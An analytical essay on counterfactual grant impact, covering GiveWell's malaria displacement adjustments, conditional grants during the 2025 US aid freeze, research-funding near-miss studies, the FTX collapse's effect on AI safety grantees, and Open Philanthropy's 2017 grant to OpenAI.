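| Chance that the Global Fund or PMI would have paid (p) | 20% | 65% |
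| Relative value of what they would do instead (v) | 14% | 14% |
| Value of the grant | 0.80 + 0.03 = 0.83 | 0.35 + 0.09 = 0.44 |
| GiveWell's published rating | about 30x | about 11x |

Displacement explains much of the gap between the ratings. It makes a dollar in Sokoto worth 1.9 times as much as one in Togo, while the ratings differ by a factor of 2.7. The rest of the gap exists because the medicine does more good per dollar in Sokoto even before accounting for displacement. Across the places covered by GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024), an untreated child's yearly risk of dying from malaria ranges from about 0.3% to 0.7%, and the yearly cost of treating a child from about $5 to $6.30. Mortality varies much more than cost, so it probably explains more of the remaining gap.

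Ben Millwood, a reader of the blog post, asked whether GiveWell treats displaced money as wasted. He suggested that this might be a fair shortcut when the other funder has many purposes, but not when it works only on malaria. GiveWell replied that it does assign value to displaced money. It rates the Global Fund's at about 4.5x and that of Gavi, the vaccine funder, at about 2x.

### Where the 14% and the 65% come from

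To estimate v, GiveWell looked at how the Global Fund had reused spare money between 2017 and 2019. It rated the Global Fund's HIV work at 1.1x, its tuberculosis work at 3.2x and seven kinds of malaria work at between 0.5x and 13.6x. These ratings average 4.6x when weighted by how often spare money went to each kind of work. The seasonal medicine in Burkina Faso rates about 31x before adjusting for displacement, so the Global Fund's other work is worth about 14% as much. GiveWell doesn't have permission to publish the data on spare money, so outsiders can't check the weights.

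The share is higher where the medicine does less good. In Togo, 4.6x is closer to 20% of the medicine's value, which raises the formula's result from 0.44 to about 0.48. A result of 0.48 means a reduction of 52%, slightly more than the 51% that is the largest GiveWell makes anywhere.

In its calculation for a $1 million grant in Burkina Faso, GiveWell counts benefits in units, each equal to the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year.

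1. The medicine produces about 105,000 units.
2. If the Global Fund or PMI would have paid, the grant only frees their money for work worth about 15,000 units, so 90,000 units are lost.
3. GiveWell puts the chance of this at 50%, so it subtracts 45,000 units, or 43%.
4. The campaign also uses about $118,000 of government staff time and other resources, which would have produced about 600 units elsewhere. There is a 50% chance that the grant is what diverts them, so GiveWell subtracts another 300 units, or 0.3%.

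The estimates of p rest on judgment. In the spreadsheet where GiveWell built them, every location starts at 25%, and staff then add or subtract percentage points for each thing they know:

| | Togo | Nigerian states where PMI works |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25 | 25 |
| Malaria funding rose between the Global Fund's 2018–20 and 2021–23 grant periods | +30 | 0 |
| PMI expanded its support for the medicine | | +10 |
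| Needs were likely to grow in 2024–26 | −15 | −15 |
| Togo used much of its malaria money on its general health system | +10 | |
| Most of Malaria Consortium's Togo money went to a region that UNICEF supports | −5 | |
| The Global Fund moves money around more than GiveWell had realised | +10 | +5 |
| Other funders take Malaria Consortium's money into account | +20 | +20 |
| More funding creates room for still more funding | −10 | −10 |
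| Nigeria may be underfunded for its needs | 0 | −15 |
| Chance that another funder would pay | 65% | 20% |

The 20 points for other funders' reactions have the most direct evidence. GiveWell knows of national malaria programmes that subtracted the money they expected from Malaria Consortium before applying to the Global Fund. In those countries, the crowding out happened before GiveWell decided on its next grant. GiveWell now tells governments and other funders that it wants its money to add to the total, but it does not know how common it is for programmes to subtract expected funding.

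### Are the probabilities only guesses?

Another reader, Angelo Tomedi, asked whether GiveWell was pulling these numbers "out of a hat", and why it didn't use ranges such as 10–30%. GiveWell agreed that the numbers were subjective guesses. It uses a single figure because it has to say yes or no to each grant, and it bases that decision partly on the final rating. It also publishes a range for each adjustment, from the 25th to the 75th percentile of what its staff think plausible.

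For Burkina Faso, GiveWell applies a 43% reduction for displacement, with a range of 23% to 64%. The rating is 18x and stays between 11x and 24x across that range, above GiveWell's bar, so the guess could be badly wrong without changing the decision. The decision was closer in GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium — SMC in Karamoja, Uganda in 2024 and Nampula, Mozambique*, where the reduction was 19%, with a range of 11% to 42%. The rating there ran from 7x to 11x, from below the bar to above it.

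A donor can also solve the formula for the value of p above which the grant is no longer worth making. With v at 14%, the medicine in Sokoto stays above the 8x bar for top charities until p reaches about 91%. In Togo the limit is about 79%, and with a bar of 10x it falls to 70%, only five percentage points above GiveWell's guess. GiveWell therefore needs a fairly precise estimate of p for Togo, but only a very rough one for Sokoto.

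GiveWell acknowledged in 2017 that these adjustments involve more guesswork than the rest of its analysis, and that putting numbers on them can give a false impression of certainty. It decided that numbers were still better, because staff then have to say how much a consideration matters. The numbers left out long-term effects, such as a government taking over a new programme after a charity proves that it works. GiveWell considered these effects only as a matter of judgment.

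### Five net distributions that AMF did not fund

Evidence about p can come from the campaigns a funder turned down. GiveWell's *What Happened in Areas Where AMF Considered Funding a Distribution* (2016) followed up five of them. GiveWell found the cases in its own past reviews and archived copies of AMF's website. To learn what happened next, it asked AMF and two people at other malaria organizations, and checked the Global Fund's reports.

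| Campaign | Nets AMF considered | Who paid instead | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, 2013 | 0.5 to 1.8 million | The World Bank, or the Global Fund and PMI | A couple of months |
| Senegal, 2013 | About 600,000 | PMI, with savings from lower net prices | About six months |
| Sierra Leone, 2013 | Over 3 million | The Global Fund and several others | Six to nine months |
| Togo, 2012 | 500,000 | The Red Cross and the United Nations Foundation | At least 18 months |
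| Cameroon, 2013 | 2 to 12 million | The Global Fund and the government | About three years |

Another funder agreed to pay in all five cases, although the Cameroon campaign had still not taken place when GiveWell published its findings. By a strict yes-or-no test, AMF's money would therefore have changed nothing. But in four of the five cases, it would have given children new nets at least six months sooner. Most countries replace their nets every three years, when many have worn out. GiveWell later found that in the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) over 80% of infants slept under a net just after a campaign, and it predicted that about 20% would three years later. A late campaign therefore prolongs the period when children have the least protection. In Sierra Leone the late campaign also took place during an Ebola outbreak, and one of GiveWell's interviewees blamed worn-out nets for a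 rise in malaria cases in Cameroon in 2015.

To replace AMF's money for nets in Sierra Leone, the Global Fund took money from other malaria work. That work would have gone ahead if AMF had paid for the nets, and v is its value.

GiveWell concluded that AMF's nets do not simply displace other funders' nets. The evidence is thin. It consists of five cases and relies mostly on people's recollections, and GiveWell did not fully establish that a lack of money caused the delays. The three-year figure for Cameroon is especially doubtful, because Global Fund records show about eight million nets distributed there in 2011, so the next campaign may not have been due until 2014.

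In 2017 GiveWell estimated about a 40% chance that a further net campaign would go unfunded without AMF, and a 70% chance that a further seasonal medicine campaign would go unfunded without Malaria Consortium. None of the five net campaigns had been abandoned, so the 40% presumably has to account for long delays too. By early 2024 GiveWell had not yet done a similar check on the medicine campaigns it turned down, though it hoped to.

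### What newer look-backs can and can't test

*Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) describes four of GiveWell's later reviews of its past grants. New Incentives, which pays caregivers in northern Nigeria small sums to have children vaccinated, averted about 8,000 deaths with its first grant, twice as many as GiveWell predicted, mainly because the cost per child was half what was expected. A programme that puts chlorine dispensers beside water sources had only about a third as many users as GiveWell had estimated. An earlier AMF grant in the DRC did about as well as expected, or slightly better.

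These three reviews test whether a programme worked as predicted, and provide little evidence about whether someone else would have paid for it. They do show that prediction errors can matter about as much as displacement, since GiveWell was wrong about New Incentives by a factor of two, which is nearly as large as its whole displacement adjustment for Togo.

The fourth review did try to estimate what would have happened without the grant. GiveWell had paid Results for Development to help Tanzania's government keep amoxicillin, an antibiotic used to treat pneumonia, in stock at health facilities. Between 2017 and 2022, availability rose from about 50% to 90%. But the government had asked for the help because it already wanted more amoxicillin, so availability might have risen anyway.

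To check, GiveWell tracked medicines that the grant didn't cover, such as paracetamol and benzylpenicillin. Their availability also rose, but more slowly, and GiveWell took the difference as a sign that the grant had helped. The comparison has the same weakness as the forest studies, because amoxicillin may differ from the other medicines in ways nobody measured. GiveWell's staff also interviewed officials in Tanzania, who said that the organization had improved their forecasts of how much amoxicillin the country needed. GiveWell still found it hard to conclude with confidence what the grant had caused.

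### Ninety-two million nets, of which half are extra

In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient Giving provided part of the money. The grant will buy up to 92 million nets, but GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026) estimates that only about 46 million of them are nets nobody would have distributed otherwise.

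The main reason is that a net has to be delivered as well as bought. Suppose each net costs $2 to buy and $2 to deliver, and the Global Fund has $100. On its own, it can buy and deliver 25 nets. If a donor spends another $100 to buy 50 nets, the Global Fund can use its $100 to deliver all of them. The donor has bought 50 nets, but households have only 25 more than they would have had.

In the DRC, GiveWell expects the Global Fund to spend about $115 million with or without the grant. The grant shifts that money from buying and delivering nets to delivery alone. All of it stays in the net campaigns, so v is close to 1, but a donor who claimed every net it bought would still be claiming twice its real effect. Each extra net costs about $6 ($276 million divided by 46 million).

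GiveWell had an unusually firm reason to think that the Global Fund would not fill the gap. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* explains that the Global Fund gives no country more than 10% of its malaria money, and the DRC has about 11% of the world's malaria deaths. A published limit is much better evidence than a guess about another funder's priorities. AMF estimated that without its money, 16 of the country's 26 provinces, with 74 million people, would get no nets in this round. AMF was asking for the grant, but GiveWell also spoke to the Global Fund and the national malaria programme.

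GiveWell is less sure how others will react to a grant this large. The grant will provide about two-thirds of the money for this round of campaigns, and other funders may give less to malaria in the DRC, now or in later rounds. GiveWell rates the grant at about 16 times its benchmark, with a range of 5.4 to 20.8. Its funding bar had fallen to 6 times the benchmark by then, so nearly all of the range is above it.

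### Paying only while the other funder is away

When the United States froze its foreign aid in January 2025, it was paying for seasonal malaria medicine in 11 countries. Organizations had to start preparing in spring for campaigns that begin around June, and nobody knew whether the money would come back. Campaigns could have been cancelled without a grant if the freeze continued, but a normal grant could have displaced the US government's money if the freeze ended.

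In April 2025 GiveWell promised about $3.2 million to organizations in six countries for training, planning and keeping key staff. GiveWell's *Short-Term SMC Campaign Gaps* describes these as recoverable grants, meaning the organizations would return any unspent money if US funding resumed during the preparations. In most places GiveWell chose the organization the US had been funding, to make it easier for the US to resume.

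By May, Cameroon was the only one of the six still without US money. GiveWell agreed to pay Jhpiego, a health nonprofit, month by month to run the campaign there, budgeted at $3.6 million in total. Before each payment, Jhpiego had to confirm that it could not get the money elsewhere. GiveWell had paid $1.8 million by the time the US resumed its funding in September, according to GiveWell's *Jhpiego — Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention Implementation in Cameroon (May 2025)*.

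Natalie Crispin, who led the work, said in a GiveWell podcast (2025) that GiveWell had promised about $8 million across the six countries, spent about $4 million, and got a small part of that back. All the campaigns went ahead, more or less on time, and total US spending on the medicine in 2025 was similar to 2024.

A contract like this removes much of the need to guess. An ordinary grant spends the whole amount whether or not another funder would have paid, so its value per dollar depends on p and v. A conditional grant spends money only when the other funder is absent, so each dollar it spends is worth 1. The chance that the other funder will pay affects how much the donor spends, but not how much good each dollar does. For a campaign that costs $100:

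| | p = 20% | p = 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grant: value per dollar spent (v = 14%) | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Conditional grant: value per dollar spent | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional grant: expected spending | $80 | $35 |

GiveWell therefore set the displacement adjustment for the Cameroon grant at zero. Its staff would probably have estimated p badly. Crispin said that in February she would have thought it unlikely that everything would turn out fine. An ordinary grant based on that view would have paid for much of what the US later funded.

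Even with the contract, the other funder may stay away because it knows that someone else will pay. GiveWell worried that its promise would take pressure off the US government and suggest that philanthropy would make up for other cuts too. From its conversations, it concluded that US officials were deciding mainly based on where their partners could still operate. GiveWell said less about whether Cameroon's own government might have paid.

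The contract also doesn't show what the money achieved. Crispin said that GiveWell "can't play the tape back". The US had said it would not pay for work done during the freeze, and most of the organizations could have covered only a couple of weeks themselves, so GiveWell's money probably filled a real gap. Without it, some campaigns might still have happened, but later or less well. Crispin argued that the grants were worth making even if they had saved only a small share of the campaigns. Teryn Maddox, GiveWell's research director, said in another GiveWell podcast (2025) that they might be its highest-impact grants of the year, though both she and Crispin were judging GiveWell's own work.

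Conditional grants also take more effort. GiveWell's staff made about 60 calls in three months and spent a long time designing loans that they never used. In one country, someone told a government official that GiveWell had committed to pay when it hadn't, and GiveWell had to correct the mistake. GiveWell also can't use the money it sets aside for a promise on other grants until the promise ends.

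### A conditional grant to an alignment organization

An alignment organization waiting for a foundation's decision is in a similar position to Jhpiego. Suppose it needs $1 million for the year starting in January, and the foundation will decide at the end of March. A donor could promise the full amount in monthly payments of about $83,000, which stop if the foundation approves the grant.

The donor doesn't have to guess what the foundation would do. If the foundation agrees to pay from April, the donor spends $250,000 to keep the staff together for three months. If it refuses, the donor pays for the whole year, knowing that its money isn't replacing the foundation's.

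The promise works only if it doesn't change the foundation's decision. US officials seem to have taken little notice of GiveWell's few million dollars, but a foundation that funds alignment may well talk to the other donors. If it learns that someone else has guaranteed the year's funding, it has a good reason to refuse and spend its $750,000 on another organization. The applicant also has less reason to try to persuade the foundation. A donor could reduce both problems by promising only three months of funding and deciding about the rest after the foundation has answered.

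## Applicants and grantees left without funding, from the NIH to FTX

A donor who can't make a conditional promise like GiveWell's can learn from applicants who didn't get funding. GiveWell did this for five net campaigns. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, rejects thousands of applicants a year and keeps their scores, so economists can compare funded and rejected applicants statistically.

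### Just above and just below the line

At the NIH, panels of scientists score each application, and an institute funds the best ones until its money runs out. Suppose it can afford the top 20%. An applicant ranked at 19% gets a grant and one ranked at 21% doesn't, although a slightly different panel could easily have reversed their order. A near-miss comparison therefore treats funding as random among applicants close to the cut-off.

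Comparing all winners with all losers gives a larger and less reliable estimate. *An output evaluation of a health research foundation's enhanced grant review process* covers 118 new researchers who applied to a Canadian foundation. Over five years, the winners published an average of 23.5 papers and the losers 17.1. But the foundation was trying to pick the better researchers, so part of that gap would probably have appeared without any grants.

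There is good evidence that NIH applicants near the funding line are alike. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) examined 102,740 grants that had scored in the top 20% and found that, within that group, scores poorly predicted how productive a grant would be.

Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) compared applicants for the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2000, in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*. The cut-off wasn't perfectly sharp. Institutes sometimes skipped down the list, and some losers reapplied and won. Jacob and Lefgren therefore had to allow for the fact that crossing the line only made a grant more likely. Here is how that works with invented numbers:

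| | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Share who get an NIH grant | 95% | 35% |
| Papers over the next five years | 15.3 | 14.7 |

The line changed the funding of only 60 applicants in every 100, so those 60 must account for the whole gap in papers:

effect of a grant = (15.3 − 14.7) / (0.95 − 0.35) = 1 paper.

Jacob and Lefgren also found a gain of one paper, or about 7%, from an NIH grant worth roughly $1.7 million. They suggested that scientists compete in a market with many funders, and those who don't win an NIH grant turn to another funder. That explanation fits their result, but they didn't prove it because they couldn't fully observe the other grants.

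If the explanation is right, one paper is too low an estimate of what money does for research, since a scientist with $1.7 million may write many more papers than one with nothing. But a donor wants to know what changes when one funder refuses, which includes the chance that another funder steps in. The estimate still leaves out the fact that a charity that funds a rejected scientist has less for somebody else, who may not appear in the comparison at all.

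### Young scientists who gave up

Some later near-miss studies also found modest effects or none. Benavente and colleagues (2012) found that Chile's national research fund increased the number of papers its winners wrote but not the quality of those papers. Lanser and colleagues (2013) found no effects from a Dutch programme for application-oriented research.

Early-career applicants seem to find replacement funding less easily. In *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt followed young Dutch scientists who had narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant. Over the next eight years, the winners collected more than twice as much research money, partly because the others applied for grants less often.

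In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang (2019) compared junior NIH applicants who narrowly missed funding with those who narrowly won it. A near miss raised the chance that a scientist would permanently disappear from the NIH system by more than 10%. The near-miss applicants who stayed later did better than the narrow winners. This may be partly because the weaker ones left, but Wang and colleagues found that this couldn't explain the whole difference.

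So a refusal can have little effect on total output and still end some careers. Alignment funders make many grants to people just entering the field, and for those grants these studies of young scientists are probably a better guide than Jacob and Lefgren's average.

### The grants that disappeared with FTX

A funder that refuses an application usually has doubts about the work. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, many alignment grantees lost their funding for a reason unrelated to their work, so the episode is closer to an experiment than ordinary rejections are.

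The FTX Future Fund gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. It opened in February 2022 and planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which 76, worth about $20 million, were for AI. On November 11, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, the staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably not honour its commitments, according to Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023).

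*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a larger figure from the New York Times, which counted more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI organizations. But $500 million of this went to the AI developer Anthropic.

The Future Fund's staff had expected that the best of the grants they found themselves would mostly have been funded anyway. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical alignment research, fits that expectation. It had received $1.25 million and spent little of it. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC promised to return the money and reported "other supporters happy to fill our funding gap". It also noted that the decision was harder for groups that had already spent FTX's money on projects they wouldn't otherwise have done.

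Korbinian Kettnaker had started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, expecting $158,000 from the fund. His college gave him until the end of January to find other money. He couldn't, and he left on February 1, Reuters reported.

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, was the main funder that stepped in. It invited applications from grantees who had lost money and promised to consider the value of continuity. But it said it would judge them by its usual standard and might refuse a sizeable share because its funding bar was rising. It later reported $753,162 in grants to help individual FTX grantees change careers. That figure excludes its grants to the organizations it rescued, which it lists among its other grants. Five months after the invitation, a reader asked how many grants had resulted, and nobody replied. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these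 pages what share of the lost AI funding Open Philanthropy replaced.

Projects that survived without the funding are also easier to find, because those that stopped had little reason to announce it, while ARC had good news to publish.

Two other things make the collapse hard to read as an experiment:

- Open Philanthropy was short of money too. It paused new grants aimed at the long-term future that November, partly because Meta's share price had fallen, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. Its main donors' fortune came from Meta. Grantees were therefore looking for a new funder at an unusually bad time, which would make them look more dependent on FTX than they would have been in a normal year.
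- FTX's bankruptcy managers also wanted back money that grantees had already received. Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report* notes that they collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. BERI, a nonprofit that supports research on existential risks, returned all its FTX money. The deadline for suing grantees passed only in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. A group that shrank in 2023 may have been saving in case of a lawsuit.

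### A programme that ran without pay

Organizations can keep going after being refused funding by using up something they can't easily replace. AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme in which newcomers to the field work in small teams on a research project, ran its ninth edition without funds. One donor gave €5,000 and five others offered $7,000, which they would get back unless the camp raised another $21,000.

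The ninth AI Safety Camp had about 150 participants even though its organizers had worked without income. They warned that they had no savings left to do it again, so a donor who counted only participants might wrongly conclude that a grant would have changed nothing. The organizers then raised just enough for a cheaper tenth edition, and according to the camp's funding request for an eleventh, one of them planned to take a break from organizing. A grant for the ninth edition would mostly have paid the organizers for work they did anyway, but by the tenth, a donor's money could decide whether the camp ran at all.

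The effect of the camp itself is a separate question. In the discussion under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a researcher at Apollo, an AI safety organization, wrote that there was "a good chance" they would never have entered the field without the camp. An organizer was less sure how many of the most successful alumni would have succeeded anyway.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a camp won't run without the grant, and 40% of its alumni who now work on alignment wouldn't have done so without the camp. A donor has to multiply the two, which gives the grant credit for 20% of those careers.

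### Lightcone after its largest funder left

In 2024 Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main donor, stopped funding some areas. That year Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that runs the discussion sites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum and the conference campus Lighthaven, asked the public for far more money than before.

| Date | Lightcone's funding |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy recommends $2.96 million over two years |
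| Late 2024 | Lightcone asks the public for about $3 million for the next 12 months |
| Plans for 2026 | It needs about $2 million, hopes for $3 million, and expects to close if it gets less than $1.4 million |
| June 2026 | Its donation page shows $1,457,155 towards a goal of $2 million |

Lightcone expected to keep the same operations going despite the drop from $3 million to $2 million. Much of the difference was a deferred interest payment that it didn't have to make again.

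The change began before the 2024 decision. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) describes $370,000 of the 2023 money as an "exit grant" for Lightcone's work outside LessWrong and new projects. Lightcone blamed "a shifting funding landscape" in its 2024 appeal, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*.

Lightcone was still running in 2026, and in July it announced Lightcone Commons, the joint grant round. One of the round's funders is Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation had withdrawn. Lightcone Commons charges a fee of up to 3% to cover its own costs. Manifund reports that the first round is expected to distribute about $45 million, so the fee could bring in up to $1.35 million.

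Small donors' response suggests Open Philanthropy's money had crowded some of them out. When Lightcone Infrastructure was becoming a separate charity, it asked for $1 million on Manifund, and the page shows $82,005 raised. The later appeal on a different site raised almost 18 times as much. But Lightcone also campaigned much harder once it faced closure, so the difference doesn't measure crowding out alone.

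The lost grants may still have made a difference even though Lightcone survived. Donors who gave it $1.46 million might otherwise have given that money to other alignment groups, and its staff had to spend time raising it. These fundraising pages don't show whether or how much other groups lost.

### Following the applicants of a 2026 round

An alignment funder could learn more by planning the comparison with unfunded applicants before it makes its grants. grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, gave away $1 million in 2026. It received 581 applications and screened out 143. Reviewers endorsed 91, and the round funded 33 projects, with an average grant of $30,303. At least 58 endorsed projects went without funding.

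Those 58 are a better comparison group than all 548 losers, but not a perfect one, because whoever chose the 33 presumably had reasons. If the reviewers gave scores, a researcher could compare only the lower-scoring winners with the higher-scoring losers.

Before announcing decisions, the funder would record each applicant's score, past work, savings and other applications. A researcher could use the past work to check whether the funded and rejected applicants were alike to begin with. Saygitov (2014), in *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists*, counted the papers of Russian applicants for five years before a competition and five years after.

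Afterwards, the funder would ask both groups the same questions:

- Did the project go ahead, when, and at what size?
- Who paid for it?
- What work is each person doing now?
- What did the project produce?

The funder could ask applicants after three months, when those it refused are deciding what to do next, and again after one year and three years. People who don't know which applicants were funded should judge the results. Lightcone Commons accepts applications imported from grantmaking.ai, so some of the 58 may get funding elsewhere within months. The funder should record that funding and keep those projects in the comparison, since other funders' reactions are part of what it is trying to measure.

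*Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators*, a study by NIH researchers, tracks each scientist's later applications, scores and awards. But it follows scientists only while they keep applying, and an alignment funder would most want to know about the people who stop. Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* recommends linking grant data to employment and earnings records to track those people.

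Rejected applicants have little reason to answer a funder's emails, and those who continued their projects may be the most willing to reply. That would make the rejected projects seem to have fared better than they did. Paying 58 applicants $100 for each of three replies would cost $17,400, less than the average grant in the round.

### How much 33 grants can reveal

Suppose that after a year, 24 of the 33 funded projects have gone ahead (73%), and so have 29 of the 58 others (50%). The difference is 23 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance could move it, is

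√(0.73 × 0.27 / 33 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 58) ≈ 0.10.

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 3 to 43 points. The funder would know that its grants probably changed something, but they could have made the difference for as few as one project in 30 or as many as nearly half. Pooling five similar rounds would narrow the interval to about nine points either side, but the funder still wouldn't know which projects had depended on its grants.

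Old applications could provide more cases to study. The report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants mostly for AI safety. The fund paid 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023 and accepted 37.4% of applications, so it turned down roughly 550.

FTX collapsed in the middle of that period, so applicants whom the fund refused in early 2022 could still try FTX's Future Fund, but those it refused in 2023 couldn't. If many more of the later group gave up, that would be evidence that a second funder matters, although the rest of the funding market had worsened too. The fund closed in August 2026, and its past applicants will get harder to trace.

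### Drawing lots among borderline applicants

Applicants who lose a funding lottery are a fair comparison group for the winners, because the winners weren't chosen for being better, provided that somebody tracks what happens to the losers. In *Research Funding* (2016), Fang and Casadevall proposed a modified lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak applications and chance decides among the rest. They argued that this would lose little because reviewers can barely rank the good applications. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a modified lottery for some grants since 2013.

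BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organization that began making grants at scale in 2026, makes enough of them to test their effect with a lottery. By November 1 it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, or about $7,200 each. It could keep funding the applications it is sure about, reject the ones it thinks are bad, and draw lots among the rest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of projects that go ahead, the lottery would need about 390 winners and 390 losers. With 30 of each, it would usually miss a difference that size.

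The lottery would be most informative for grants large enough to change what somebody does. BlueDot's Rapid Grants go up to $20,000 and can pay for travel or an event, which some people would have paid for themselves. Its Career Transition Grants generally start at $20,000, go up to $200,000 and let people switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, so a refusal might well keep someone in another job. A study of those grants would need several years to see whether applicants who lost the lottery made the switch anyway. Its results would also be of little use in deciding whether to give $5 million to an established organization, which has staff, savings and several funders to fall back on.

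## The 2017 grant to OpenAI and research that might have happened anyway

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory a little over a year old. A funding lottery can't measure the effect of a single grant to an organization with staff and wealthy backers. People have instead argued for years about what OpenAI would have done without the money, and some think the grant made things worse.

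### What Open Philanthropy paid for

OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a broader grant of $10 million a year for three years as general support. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would also join OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, although it thought the money would probably do some good by itself. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research and close study of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence than organizations working only on reducing risk.

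The grant therefore has two counterfactuals, one for the money and one for the board seat. OpenAI might have found another donor or done less research if it had not received the money. If the grant had not come with a seat, the board would have made its decisions with a different member or with one fewer.

### Three percent or a fifth

OpenAI had announced $1 billion in funding commitments when it opened, so the grant looked like 3% of its funding. Most of the billion never arrived. OpenAI (2024) reported that the nonprofit had received less than $45 million in total from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

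| | Amount | Open Philanthropy's grant as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments announced in 2015 | $1 billion | 3% |
| Donations the nonprofit actually raised | about $135 million | 22% |
| Donations raised in 2018 | just under $50 million | 20% (one year's $10 million) |
| Microsoft's investment in 2019 | $1 billion | 3% |

Musk paused his quarterly donations to OpenAI in 2017, and in 2018 OpenAI raised half of the $100 million it had hoped for. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later testified that it was running "on a shoestring", according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports from tax filings that the nonprofit's expenses in 2018 were $51 million.

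In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, which brought in much larger sums. The investor Vinod Khosla put in $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026). His investment was larger than Open Philanthropy's funding over three years. By April 2026 the company was worth $852 billion, PBS (2026) reported.

### Would someone else have paid?

Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation supplied the money, thinks the grant changed little about OpenAI's finances. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he put the chance that OpenAI would not have started up without it at "effectively 0%". He thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have done its 2019 fundraising and created its for-profit company earlier. He also thought the other early donors might have given more instead.

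When Musk withheld money in late 2017, another donor covered salaries and operations, which is some evidence that other donors would have replaced the grant. But OpenAI also missed its 2018 fundraising goal by half, which suggests that few donors were waiting to replace a missing $10 million. Moskovitz also argued that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on the original $1 billion, but the donation totals make that hard to believe. Altman's account of the shortage should be discounted somewhat too, since he gave it in a trial against Musk and had reason to stress the harm Musk did.

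A critic on the forum compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn. The critic argued that each expensive experiment had a small chance of producing an impressive model, that OpenAI needed one before investors would offer large sums, and that with $30 million less it would have run fewer experiments. Moskovitz replied that OpenAI could have raised a smaller round at a lower valuation based on smaller results, as he had seen another AI lab do while he was on its board.

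The grant probably added to what OpenAI could spend in 2018, but it's much less clear that the extra spending changed where the company was by 2020.

### The endorsement and the seat

Ben Hoffman's 2017 blog post *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* started from the 3% figure. If the grant was too small to matter to OpenAI financially, OpenAI must have wanted something else from it, and Hoffman thought this was Open Philanthropy's public support. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. A newcomer deciding where to work or donate would take that as a recommendation.

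Readers objected that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, and that pledges are not the same as money received. Hoffman answered the second objection by considering two cases. If $30 million was a lot to OpenAI, the grant helped scale up an organization that he believed was increasing the danger. If it was a little, OpenAI's benefit from the grant was to its reputation. The donation totals support the first case more than Hoffman expected, at least for the years before 2019.

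Defenders of the grant mainly cite Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board. In early 2018, OpenAI listed only four board members, Karnofsky and three people who ran the organization. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky encouraged the leadership to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to establish what any director changed.

Karnofsky left the board after his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found the rival company Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, later joined it. In November 2023 the directors fired Altman, but he returned within days and Toner lost her seat. Critics take this as proof that the seat achieved very little. One defender points out that forecasters at the time thought Altman might well not return, and that a fair judgment of the grant must consider its chance of success as well as the result.

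Some defenders also credited the board seat with OpenAI's 2023 promise to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on alignment over four years. If OpenAI's computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, that amount would be less than 0.1% of what it had in 2027. Nobody has shown that the seat led to the promise, and OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the work in 2024.

Karnofsky probably wouldn't have had the board seat without the grant. According to Moskovitz, Altman offered it casually, as an invitation Open Philanthropy was free to decline. But people with similar views can reach the board in other ways. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, appointed Paul Christiano to its board in 2026. Christiano was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it made the grant.

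### Additional and harmful

A simple sum shows how people who agree about most of the facts can disagree about the grant:

value of the grant = (1 − p)·M + S + E.

Here p is the chance that other donors would have supplied the money, M is the effect of giving OpenAI more money, S is the effect of the seat, and E is the effect of the endorsement. M, S and E can each be negative.

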